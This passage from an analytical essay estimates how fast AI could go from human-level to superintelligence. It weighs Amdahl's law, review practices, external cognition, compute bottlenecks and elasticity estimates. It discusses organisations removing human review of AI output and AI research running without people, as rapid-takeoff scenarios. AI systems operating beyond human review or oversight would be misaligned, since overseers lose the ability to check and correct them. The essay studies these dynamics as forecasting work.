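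*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who think human review prevents AI from delivering its promised productivity and people who think humans must stay accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Others want human review only for selected concerns. How much of the work humans do therefore depends on what organisations are willing to leave unchecked as well as on what machines can do.

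#### Why AI sometimes slows people down

METR's 2025 randomised trial reached a very different result. As He and colleagues report, the experienced open-source developers who took part were 19% slower with AI. Amdahl's law can't produce a slowdown as long as the machine is faster than the person, because it assumes that handing work over costs nothing. In practice people have to explain the task, wait for the answer, read it and correct it. If this new work takes a fraction c of the original time, the speed-up becomes

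S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s + c)

If machines a thousand times as fast as people take over 80% of a job, the whole job gets done about 5 times as fast. If supervising them takes 20% of the original time, the speed-up falls to about 2.5. In METR's trial, if tasks took 19% longer with AI, the work added by using it must have taken more time than the AI saved, by nearly a fifth of the original time. Faster chips would have made almost no difference unless most of that added time was spent waiting for the AI.

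The trial tested AI from early 2025, so its result is an outdated estimate of what current systems can do. He and colleagues suggest that the type of project also matters. In their company, AI raised output by 44% in codebases from 2022 or later, but by only about 12% in older ones, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The participants in METR's trial worked on mature projects. He and colleagues also cite controlled experiments on isolated tasks, in which developers were 21% to 56% faster with AI, and a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, which found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most.

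The measured gain also depends on how long a study runs. At the company with the doubling target, developers submitted only about 12% more pull requests when they first adopted AI. The estimated gain reached 51% after three months and 99% after nine. Part of that increase could come from people learning to use the tools, and part from better models, three of which came out during the study. When the researchers tested for the effect of a made-up model release in August 2025, a month without a real one, the estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases. It therefore remains unclear how much of the fall in human time came from AI needing less help and how much from people getting better at giving it.

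None of these studies shows a gain close to the speed difference between the machines and the people using them. The gains are tens of percent, or at most a doubling, which is what Amdahl's law predicts if people still do about half of the work or more. These results are consistent with both the objection that shared speed leads to gradual growth and the reply that people are holding the machines back.

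### The human share in AI research

For a takeoff, the human share of AI research matters most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures one part of that share by counting how many pull requests in public code received a formal review from at least one person other than the author. It covers 1,278 code repositories from 179 prominent AI developers and another 857 on AI topics from 45 larger organisations.

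By the end of the period, 17% of the pull requests contained signs that AI had helped write the code. The true share is probably higher, since not all use of AI leaves a trace. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, the same as in early 2024, before coding agents came into use. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it.

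The rate was much lower for developers the audit classes as "fleet operators". People reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% for the same class in early 2024. Fleet operators thus received less review than others even before agents arrived, but the decline since then is consistent with the most automated work losing human review fastest. Public code may not be typical of the internal work at AI companies, where the most advanced research takes place. People also contribute more than review, including choosing the questions and judging the results.

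OpenAI reports that its own agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed, which comes closer to measuring the whole human share. The figure doesn't include how long each intervention took, and the wait for help could matter more than the work of helping. Suppose an agent works 50 times as fast as a person and so finishes an eight-hour task in about 10 minutes, but in half of its tasks it gets stuck and waits 30 minutes for somebody to notice and answer. The average task then takes about 25 minutes, which makes the agent about 20 times as fast as a person. If its successor works 1,000 times as fast as a person but gets stuck just as often and waits just as long, the average task still takes more than 15 minutes, so a 20-fold increase in the agent's speed gets the work done only about 1.6 times as fast.

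Reducing the number of interventions would help much more. If only one task in a hundred required the half-hour wait, the agent that works 1,000 times as fast would finish the average eight-hour task in under a minute, about 600 times sooner than a person. Such reliability comes mostly from better software and training. Faster hardware contributes indirectly, by letting an agent check its work or try again before it asks for help.

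### When the objection stops applying

The objection that people already share the speed of computers implies gradual progress as long as AI research needs substantial human work. If getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 50 years of research, and machines work a thousand times as fast as people, humans must do less than about 2% of the research for it to take under a year, Gloor's limit for a rapid takeoff. Even with no human work, a takeoff lasting days would require either less research or faster machines.

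A fast takeoff requires only AI research, not the whole economy, to run without people. Drivers, nurses and most office workers could keep working at human speed while an AI company's machines improved their own software. Economy-wide averages, on which Vinding partly relies, could therefore show little acceleration until the takeoff was well under way. He would answer that better AI also needs hardware, energy and materials from the rest of the economy, but that limit is separate from the speed of human researchers.

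Grace's comparison still matters after machines take over the last human task, because it determines how large the final jump in speed is. Suppose that just before then, machines are a thousand times as fast as people and do 99% of the research. People and machines together are then 91 times as fast as unaided people, so automating the last 1% makes research only 11 times faster. If machines had been doing 80%, automating the rest would make research 200 times faster. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a commenter who expects the smaller jump. The commenter argues that by the time an AI is nearly human-level, the tools ordinary programmers use would already include most of what could help it develop software.

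The two cases lead to very different takeoffs, even if they take a similar time overall. Suppose superintelligence would take unaided people another 50 years of research, and people now do 20% of the work. If the human share halves every year, progress speeds up from 5 times the unaided pace to about 39 times, and superintelligence arrives after about three years and five months, while people are still doing some of the research. Governments would see the research speeding up from year to year. If the share instead stays at 20% for five years and then falls to zero, half of the research takes those five years and the other half takes nine days.

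The evidence from programmers doesn't settle which case is more likely. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the human share fell over many months, and some kinds of code were harder to automate than others, which favours a gradual decline. But an organisation can stop reviewing its AI's work by changing a rule, as StrongDM did, and the human share of that step then falls to zero at once.

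People could also decide to keep some of the work for themselves. Machines a thousand times as fast as people could do 50 years of research in 18 days. If people did 1% of the work, it would take between six and seven months, which is still a fast takeoff by Gloor's limit. If they did 5%, it would take about two and a half years, provided that no rival left more of the work to machines.

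## How much of human cognition lies outside the brain

People do little of their best thinking with their brains alone. An engineer who designs a bridge relies on mathematics and software that others developed, and on a firm that divides the work among specialists. External cognition consists of the tools, records, institutions and inherited knowledge that a mind uses to solve problems. The second main objection to the hardware argument is that most human ability comes from external cognition. If so, a machine with better hardware than the brain has surpassed only a small part of what makes people capable, and it will gain less than premise 2 assumes.

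François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that people's ability to design AI resides mainly in their collective tools. He compares improving only an agent's brain to speeding up only a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't increase the factory's output. People's tools have long been helping to improve each other, and Chollet expects better brains to make no more difference to that process than earlier inventions did. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

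### Three claims about external cognition

The objection can draw on three claims. One comes from "The Extended Mind" (1998), by Chalmers and fellow philosopher Andy Clark. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries, and Inga, who remembers the address. They argue that the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. This claim makes no difference to the speed of a takeoff. A database could likewise count as part of an AI's mind, but the AI would work just as fast either way. Chalmers evidently saw no conflict between the claim and an intelligence explosion, which he defended in 2010.

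The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people learn most of their abilities from a culture accumulated over many generations. European explorers starved in places where the local population lived well, because intelligence couldn't replace knowledge of which plants to eat and how to prepare them. Henrich's claim implies that a fast mind with no access to culture would achieve little. But the need for culture would slow a takeoff only if an AI couldn't absorb it quickly.

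Vinding claims that the ability to achieve goals depends more on technology and institutions than on cognitive ability. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using means such as technological artifacts.

The objection depends on Vinding's claim and on an assumption he doesn't always state, that an AI could not take over or extend external cognition at its own speed. Without that assumption, even if external cognition made up nine-tenths of human ability, the AI would acquire it along with everything else.

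### Cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals

Vinding objects to Gloor's use of the word "intelligence" for both of these abilities, because it makes a machine that reasons better seem automatically better at everything. He notes that most engines and power plants already reach 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so even a perfect designer couldn't double their efficiency more than twice. He adds that natural selection often favoured longer teeth or stronger muscles over a better brain, and asks why cognition should now be the best use of nearly all resources.

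He is right that the two abilities differ. But a takeoff ends when AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, and that could happen even if the world's engines stayed the same. Limits on engines mostly affect what a superintelligence could do after it arrived. They affect the length of the takeoff only where improving the AI depends on something other than thinking.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a similar problem about AI design. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper against the singularity hypothesis, he accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the capacity to design. A system that reasons better than its makers might still design poor successors if good design depends on knowledge or equipment it lacks. Vinding thinks this is the normal situation. He writes that even the best programmers know only a tiny part of how to make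 better machines, because the knowledge is spread across the whole economy.

### Pilot whales

Vinding argues that humans built a civilisation because they had skilful hands, an upright walk and vocal cords suited to speech, as well as powerful brains. He offers long-finned pilot whales as a counterexample to the idea that brains matter most to what an animal can do. The whales have more than twice as many neurons as humans in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but have not built a civilisation.

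The whale count comes from Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*. They took one hemisphere from each of ten whales, cut it into slabs, and counted neurons in small samples under a microscope. Scaling up gave an average of 37.2 billion neurons, which they describe as "almost twice as many as humans". Dividing by a human count of 16 billion raises the ratio to 2.3, but other researchers obtained that count by a different method. The scaling up was also considerable, since Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, each representing about 190 million.

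A more recent count suggests that the figure is much too high. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, broke down the entire right half of a whale's brain into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples of it. Because they stirred the suspension until it was uniform, it mattered much less which part they sampled. They estimated that the whole brain had 3.2 billion cortical neurons. An earlier estimate for the same species, made by the microscope method, was 12.8 billion.

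Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues conclude that such estimates have "grossly overestimated" the number of neurons in whale brains, and they suspect that the earlier teams sampled too little tissue. For pilot whales, they cite a prediction of about 3 billion, less than a fifth of the human number. That prediction comes from *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, which applied to whales the relation between brain size and neuron number found in their hoofed relatives. The new count covers only one hemisphere of one minke whale, and the team did not recount a pilot whale. But if the earlier, higher estimate for pilot whales is also too high by a factor of four, the true number is about 9 billion, still well below the human one.

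So Vinding's example is probably false. Even a correct neuron count would reveal little about how well whales think. A passage in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* attributes whales' lower processing capacity to a thin cortex, widely spaced neurons and slow signals. The opposite conclusion, that people dominate the planet because they have the most cortical neurons, is also uncertain. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, the evidence that raw neuron counts determine cognitive performance is ambiguous even among primates, the most studied group.

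### Chess players and perfect play

Some writers who expect a fast takeoff place an ordinary person and Einstein close together on a scale of intelligence, with room for machines far above both. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses chess to argue that the human range may be wide and the room above it small. A beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, while Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would reach about 3600.

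The first two numbers come from ordinary play, but any figure for the ceiling is indirect because nobody has a perfect player to test. Regan and Haworth rate people by comparing their moves with the choices of strong chess programs. One kind of estimate extends such a scale to a player who never makes a mistake. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses a higher estimate, roughly 4000, from the chess journalist Frederic Friedel.

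If the stronger player's rating is higher by d, the weaker player's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

| Players | Difference in rating | Games in which the weaker player expects to score one point |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner against Carlsen | 2,582 | 2.9 million |
| Carlsen against a perfect player rated 3600 | 718 | 63 |
| Carlsen against a perfect player rated 4000 | 1,118 | 625 |

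Even with the higher ceiling, Carlsen is much closer to perfect play than a beginner is to Carlsen, so Vinding's comparison holds, but it supports less than he wants it to. If perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, as most experts believe, a strong human will occasionally draw against a perfect player, which keeps the rating ceiling low however much further ahead the machine can calculate. Scientific research has no rules that impose such a ceiling. Carlsen's distance from perfect play also looks small on the rating scale but would be decisive in a match. Against a perfect player rated 3600, he would expect to score between one and two points in a hundred games.

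The wide range of human skill also doesn't show that human brains differ greatly. Beginners and champions have similar brains, but champions have spent years studying with teachers and recorded games. This supports Vinding's view of culture better than it supports his view that little room remains above human intelligence.

Chess history provides some evidence for a gradual takeoff. Vinding reports that computers needed more than four decades, and a million times more computing power, to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. But human programmers made the improvements, so the four decades don't indicate how long the same progress would take if the programs improved themselves.

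### Chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers

The most direct reply to the objection is a comparison with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee in a research centre has hands and lives among human tools, buildings and teachers, but it will never learn physics because it can't use this external cognition. So even if the brain accounts for only a small share of what people achieve, the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's determines whether the rest is useful. Yudkowsky therefore asks why Chollet's argument doesn't also rule out humans, since chimpanzees too are small parts of a larger system, yet a related species far surpassed them.

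Vinding accepts that any educated person can learn things no chimpanzee can. He attributes this to our capacity for language, our strong tendency to learn from others and our cooperation within groups, and notes that chimpanzees beat people at some tests of working memory. But he denies that AI could be as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. He argues that gaining language and cumulative technology were steps from zero to one, and that a species can take each only once. For example, a superintelligence could refine our already very accurate predictions of the planets' motion, but it couldn't repeat the leap from having no physics to having some.

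This may well be right about how intelligible a superintelligence would be, since people can reason about minds more capable than their own, but it doesn't limit how fast a takeoff could go. In 1517 people already had language, writing and a long tradition of technology. Yudkowsky points out that they still wouldn't have recognised the design for an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure and temperature are related. The five centuries of progress since then needed no new step of the kind Vinding describes. If AIs could make progress a thousand times faster, they would match those five centuries in six months.

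Vinding also argues that civilisation has many necessary parts. He writes that without hands, speech, trucks, screwdrivers or the internet, people would be almost helpless or unable to keep their civilisation going. The same is true of brains, so the argument doesn't show that they matter less than the other parts. It also doesn't show what happens when one part improves and the others stay the same. A car needs wheels, fuel and an engine, but a stronger engine still makes it faster until the wheels or the road become the limit.

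Human prehistory is ambiguous evidence about how much the brain contributes and how much culture does. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that present-day humanity might count as close to a collective superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when everyone lived by hunting and gathering. People in the late Pleistocene had roughly the brains we have, so nearly all the gain since then must have come from larger populations, better communication and accumulated knowledge, which supports Vinding. But chimpanzees accumulated almost nothing over the same period, which suggests that the human brain matters too. Bostrom, in a passage that Vinding quotes, calls humans probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".

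Human brains barely changed while culture grew enormously. History therefore shows how much culture can add to a fixed brain, but not what would happen if brains became ten times faster while culture stayed the same, which is the case that matters for the takeoff debate. Hunter-gatherers also had to invent agriculture, writing and mathematics, whereas an AI built in the 2020s starts with all of them. The thousands of years that people spent on these inventions are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI would take to go further.

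### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Chollet's evidence includes children who grow up without human contact and later can't acquire language. He infers that intelligence must be largely in the culture. Yudkowsky replies that the visual cortex also fails to develop properly in an animal that grows up in darkness, though nobody thinks light contains the instructions for seeing. Brains could evolve to depend on light and the company of other people because both were nearly always present. The failure of isolated children therefore shows that the brain needs culture to develop, but not how much of the finished ability culture supplies.

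Chollet also observes that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve all its outstanding problems. Yudkowsky replies that this compares nearly identical minds. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so we can infer little from his life about what a mind with those advantages could do. This is a fair reply, and it removes a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that such a mind would achieve much more.

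Yudkowsky's most concrete example is again Go. Human players inherit centuries of recorded games, and no one who had to work out how to play well alone could beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero worked it out in three days and played better than any human. MIRI presents this as a case of a machine rebuilding an entire body of external cognition by itself. Yudkowsky adds that human civilisation also had to teach itself, since people had no aliens to learn from. He sees no reason why a more general system couldn't learn to do science in a similar way.

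Vinding regards such results as the product of long development rather than a leap made in days. AlphaZero, the version that also plays chess, ran an algorithm that many people had spent years developing, on hardware that had taken decades to develop. Its advantage over existing programs was also moderate. Against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Although the machines did without human knowledge of Go and chess, they depended on human knowledge of chips and machine learning. An AI trying to improve itself would depend on that knowledge too, but would already have it.

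Yudkowsky answers Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design with a thought experiment. He imagines AI researchers running a thousand times faster inside a simulated environment, with computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, so even he allows that 95% of the extra speed could be wasted. At that pace, fifty years of research would take one year, which is Gloor's limit for a rapid takeoff. If computers were a thousand times faster but researchers worked at their normal speed, he guesses that progress would speed up by at most a factor of 5. He offers these guesses only to show that brains could be an important bottleneck without being the only one.

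Yudkowsky also questions how well human institutions combine their members' thinking. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky infers that slow speech wastes much of a large group's thinking power, and that an AI connected directly to its own tools and copies might waste less. One game is weak evidence, and chess is unusually hard to divide among many players. Building a chip factory is much easier to divide, and no single person could do it.

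### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

The performance of AI models also depends on what surrounds them. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore to find out the rules and the goal. A harness is the software that connects a model to such a test and determines what the model can carry over from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

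The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model keep any notes it writes and is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
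|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* supports the objection by showing that a better harness can help a model more than additional reasoning does. Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 percentage points. In the Standard harness, low effort scored worse than none. Across the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. Most of what determined the result was therefore outside the model and its chips.

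Proponents of a fast takeoff can use the same numbers. The support that raised the score was software, so OpenAI could give it to every copy of Astra at once, without an institution having to develop around the model first. The better run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the worse one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that retained reasoning and condensed conversations also helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

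The model also mattered a great deal. According to TNW, Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, so replacing Sol with Astra in the same harness added 55 points. Changing Astra's harness at maximum effort added 36. The two effects can't be fully separated, because a score near 100% leaves little room for further gains and Astra may be better than Sol at using any support it gets.

It is also debatable whether the Provider Adapter harness counts as external cognition. It mostly preserves Astra's own earlier thinking, so it resembles working memory more than a library or a laboratory. Astra came closer to tool use in a different test, which used an advanced setup called PRO-LONG. There it could run its own code, and it built programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a navigation program, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. This is cumulative technology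 on a tiny scale, made by one system within a single task. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Copying external cognition and rebuilding it

How much external cognition slows a takeoff depends on how an AI gets it. Much of human culture is already in a form that machines can copy. Language models train on books, articles, web pages and code, and they can use search engines, databases and simulators that were built for people. Yudkowsky notes that a machine can copy what another has learned, while every newborn human starts from scratch. If nearly everything an AI researcher needs can be copied, external cognition hardly delays a takeoff, however large its share of human ability. It may even shorten one, because a million copies of an AI can use a new tool the same day one of them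 writes it.

Some useful knowledge is not written down. Laboratories and factories rely on skills that people pass on by working together, and on judgements about whom to trust and which published results will hold up. A model can learn these only if someone has recorded them or if it can practise.

Institutions are harder to copy than books. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. A shop employee can stop a thief within seconds, but the company may have needed months or years to work out the procedures that put the employee there. An organisation made up only of AIs might avoid this problem. If its members thought and communicated a thousand times faster than people, a decision that takes a human company three months could take about two hours. An organisation that has to wait for customers, courts or regulators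 would gain far less, because those still move at a human pace.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagree about how much science would gain from better organisation. One reports that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, blames the way science organises itself, and expects that solving the problem would produce results similar to a fast singularity. The discussion doesn't include the data behind this estimate. A researcher who worked on graphene instead attributes the slowdown to easy discoveries running out. Many people could do the first graphene experiments, but each later one was much more complicated. Better-organised AIs would avoid the organisational problem but would still face increasingly complicated experiments.

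The size of external cognition matters less than how much of it has to be built anew, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose again that superintelligence is 50 years of research away and that AIs work a thousand times faster than people. Suppose also that 90% of the research consists of developing external cognition, such as new tools, shared standards and organisations. If AIs can do all of this development at their own speed, the research takes 18 days. If 5% of the development has to happen at the pace of human institutions, the research takes about two years and three months, which is too long for a fast takeoff by Gloor's limit. If 20% does, it takes nine years.

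## What stays slow when thinking is fast

Vinding guessed that much faster minds would hardly have halved the time it took to produce AlphaZero's hardware. If infinitely fast designers could only halve the time, half of it was spent on something other than thinking. Premise 4 of the hardware argument, that thinking is what limits progress in AI, would then be wrong about hardware. In the same essay, Vinding quotes a line saying that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may hold back economic growth, which fits this case too.

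Three things might still slow down a fast-thinking AI that does its own research. Chips and power plants take time to build. Experiments and training runs take time on existing chips. New ideas may get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

### Chips and power plants

In the speed explosion, AI chip designers double their own speed with every two years of working time, so all the doublings fit into four calendar years. Suppose instead that a quarter of the first cycle, six months, goes on manufacturing and testing that can't speed up. Only the other eighteen months shrink by half each time, so the doublings take

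2 + 1.25 + 0.88 + 0.69 + 0.59 + … years

The time each doubling takes approaches six months instead of zero, so the sum of these times has no limit. The designers still get faster forever, but they reach a thousand times human speed after eight years instead of four.

| Part of each cycle that can't speed up | Ten doublings, starting at human speed | Ten doublings, starting at 100 times human speed |
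|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 2 weeks |
| 1 month | 4.7 years | 10 months |
| 3 months | 6 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 8 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 12 years | 10 years |

A slow stage delays the fastest takeoffs most. Designers who start at a hundred times human speed need two weeks without a slow stage, but five years if each generation of chips spends six months in a factory. Vinding's guess about AlphaZero corresponds to the last row, where half of the original two years is fixed.

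How long the slow stage lasts depends on what the new chips require. If only the chip's layout changes, an existing production line can make it in the usual time, but a new manufacturing process may need new machines and a new factory. AIs could shorten some of this work by planning it better or by running robots, but people would first have to build a factory to make the robots.

The world's stock of AI computing power already grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate used in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That growth comes from building more chips as well as better ones, so it doesn't measure the speed of a single machine. Still, a design loop that settles at six months per doubling would not be dramatically faster than the growth that money and construction already produce.

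Local opposition can also slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the last three years were worth $85 billion.

None of this matters if a takeoff can happen on existing chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves its own software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. Only the software loop can run without a factory, because a better algorithm can reach every existing chip within days. The case for a takeoff in months therefore depends mostly on software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made that case in Forethought's 2025 report on automated AI research.

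### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which take computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training runs of its products. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested.

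How much that would slow them depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a laboratory trying to keep its costs down would increase its computing per researcher if the price of computing fell by 1% relative to wages. At an elasticity of zero, the laboratory needs computing and researchers in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. The higher the elasticity, the more easily the laboratory can make up for missing chips with more thought.

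The usual formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same however lopsided the mix becomes. With equal weights on both inputs, it is

research output = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ)

Both inputs are measured as multiples of their present amounts, so present output is 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and with computing fixed the formula becomes 1/(½ + ½/labour). A hundred times the labour gives an output of 1.98. As labour grows without limit, output approaches 2, because the labour term shrinks to zero and only the computing term remains. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities, and its last column applies the result to the 50 years of research that separate human-level AI from superintelligence in the earlier examples.

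| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour | Shortest time for 50 years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 25 years |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 | 12.5 years |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 9 years |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 19 months |
| 0.87 | 6.8 | 102 | 6 months |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 | 18 days |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | No limit |

A takeoff shorter than Gloor's limit of a year needs research to go more than 50 times faster, which on these assumptions requires an elasticity above about 0.85. Even then, the ceiling makes such a speedup look easier than it is, because output approaches the ceiling very slowly as labour increases. Making research 50 times faster takes about two million times the present labour at an elasticity of 0.87, and 2,500 times at an elasticity of 1.

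The ceiling also depends on the equal weights, which amount to assuming that a laboratory today would gain as much from 1% more researchers as from 1% more chips. At an elasticity of 0.83, the ceiling would fall from 32 to about 8 if computing had two-thirds of the weight, and rise to 243 if labour did.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates for other industries imply a ceiling on how much extra thinking could speed up AI software progress if compute stayed fixed, somewhere between about 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI used one of these estimates, an elasticity of substitution between labor and capital of 0.7 in American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end early. But manufacturing differs from AI research, so an estimate from AI companies would be better evidence.

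#### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) provide two such figures, which contradict each other. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how computing power per researcher changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

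Measuring raw computing power gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and chips, which would make them easy to exchange and leave no ceiling on progress. Measuring near-frontier experiments instead, meaning the number of training runs as large as the company's biggest models that its research computing could support, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

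The two results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing even as each operation became much cheaper relative to wages, which means they were replacing something else with it. But the largest models grew so quickly that one experiment at their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Measured by the price of an experiment, companies were spending a growing share on the input whose price had risen most, which means they had no good substitute for it.

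Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They warn that this could make the estimate for frontier experiments badly wrong, since it implies that the number of such experiments never changed. The 90% figure for OpenAI suggests that the company's true ratio of research to training computing in 2024 may have been about 27 times higher, although the two sources may measure different things. Getting the ratio wrong would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over time.

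The estimate from raw computing power is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, though they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, the ceiling would be above 300, high enough for a very fast takeoff, but it would be only 14 if the true elasticity were one standard error lower, at 0.79.

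#### Whether small experiments are enough

Forethought's note gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than the economic estimates imply. Those estimates come from industries in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, whereas a takeoff would raise it many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Fast AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures in the table, but the figures could be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic, because nobody has tested the formula at such extremes.

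The note also argues that the lowest ceilings are hard to believe. At an elasticity of 0.5, trillions of superintelligent researchers would only double the speed of progress, even though they could choose better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early. In a survey, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, and their median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but they are hard to reconcile with a ceiling of two or four times.

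Its most important reply is that better software also increases the number of experiments that can be run. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow during the takeoff, so the assumption behind the ceiling fails. A sceptic can answer that experiments on less capable models teach little about more capable ones. The only useful experiments would then be those near the size of the largest models, and their number doesn't rise, because the largest models use the more efficient algorithms too.

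Forethought responds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. If that is right, it contradicts Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number stayed constant, and it counts against an elasticity near zero. But total computing power grew enormously in those years. The record therefore shows that researchers could make progress with fewer near-frontier experiments, but it doesn't show that they could do so with a fixed stock of chips.

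Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. It claims that the exact value within this range makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but by its own formula the difference appears earlier. With a thousand times the labour, research goes 10 times faster at 0.83 and 32 times faster at 1. Fifty years of research would then take about five years at 0.83 and about a year and a half at 1.

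The note puts the chance of a software explosion despite limited computing power at 10% to 40%. It defines a software explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A rise too slow to meet this demanding definition could still be too quick for governments.

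Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress of about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would give no benefit until somebody built a bigger cluster, so AIs confined to existing chips would soon stop improving. But the gap may have arisen because companies were building bigger clusters every year, which gave their researchers a reason to look for ideas that worked on them. Researchers confined to existing chips might look for different ideas.

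### Ideas that get harder to find

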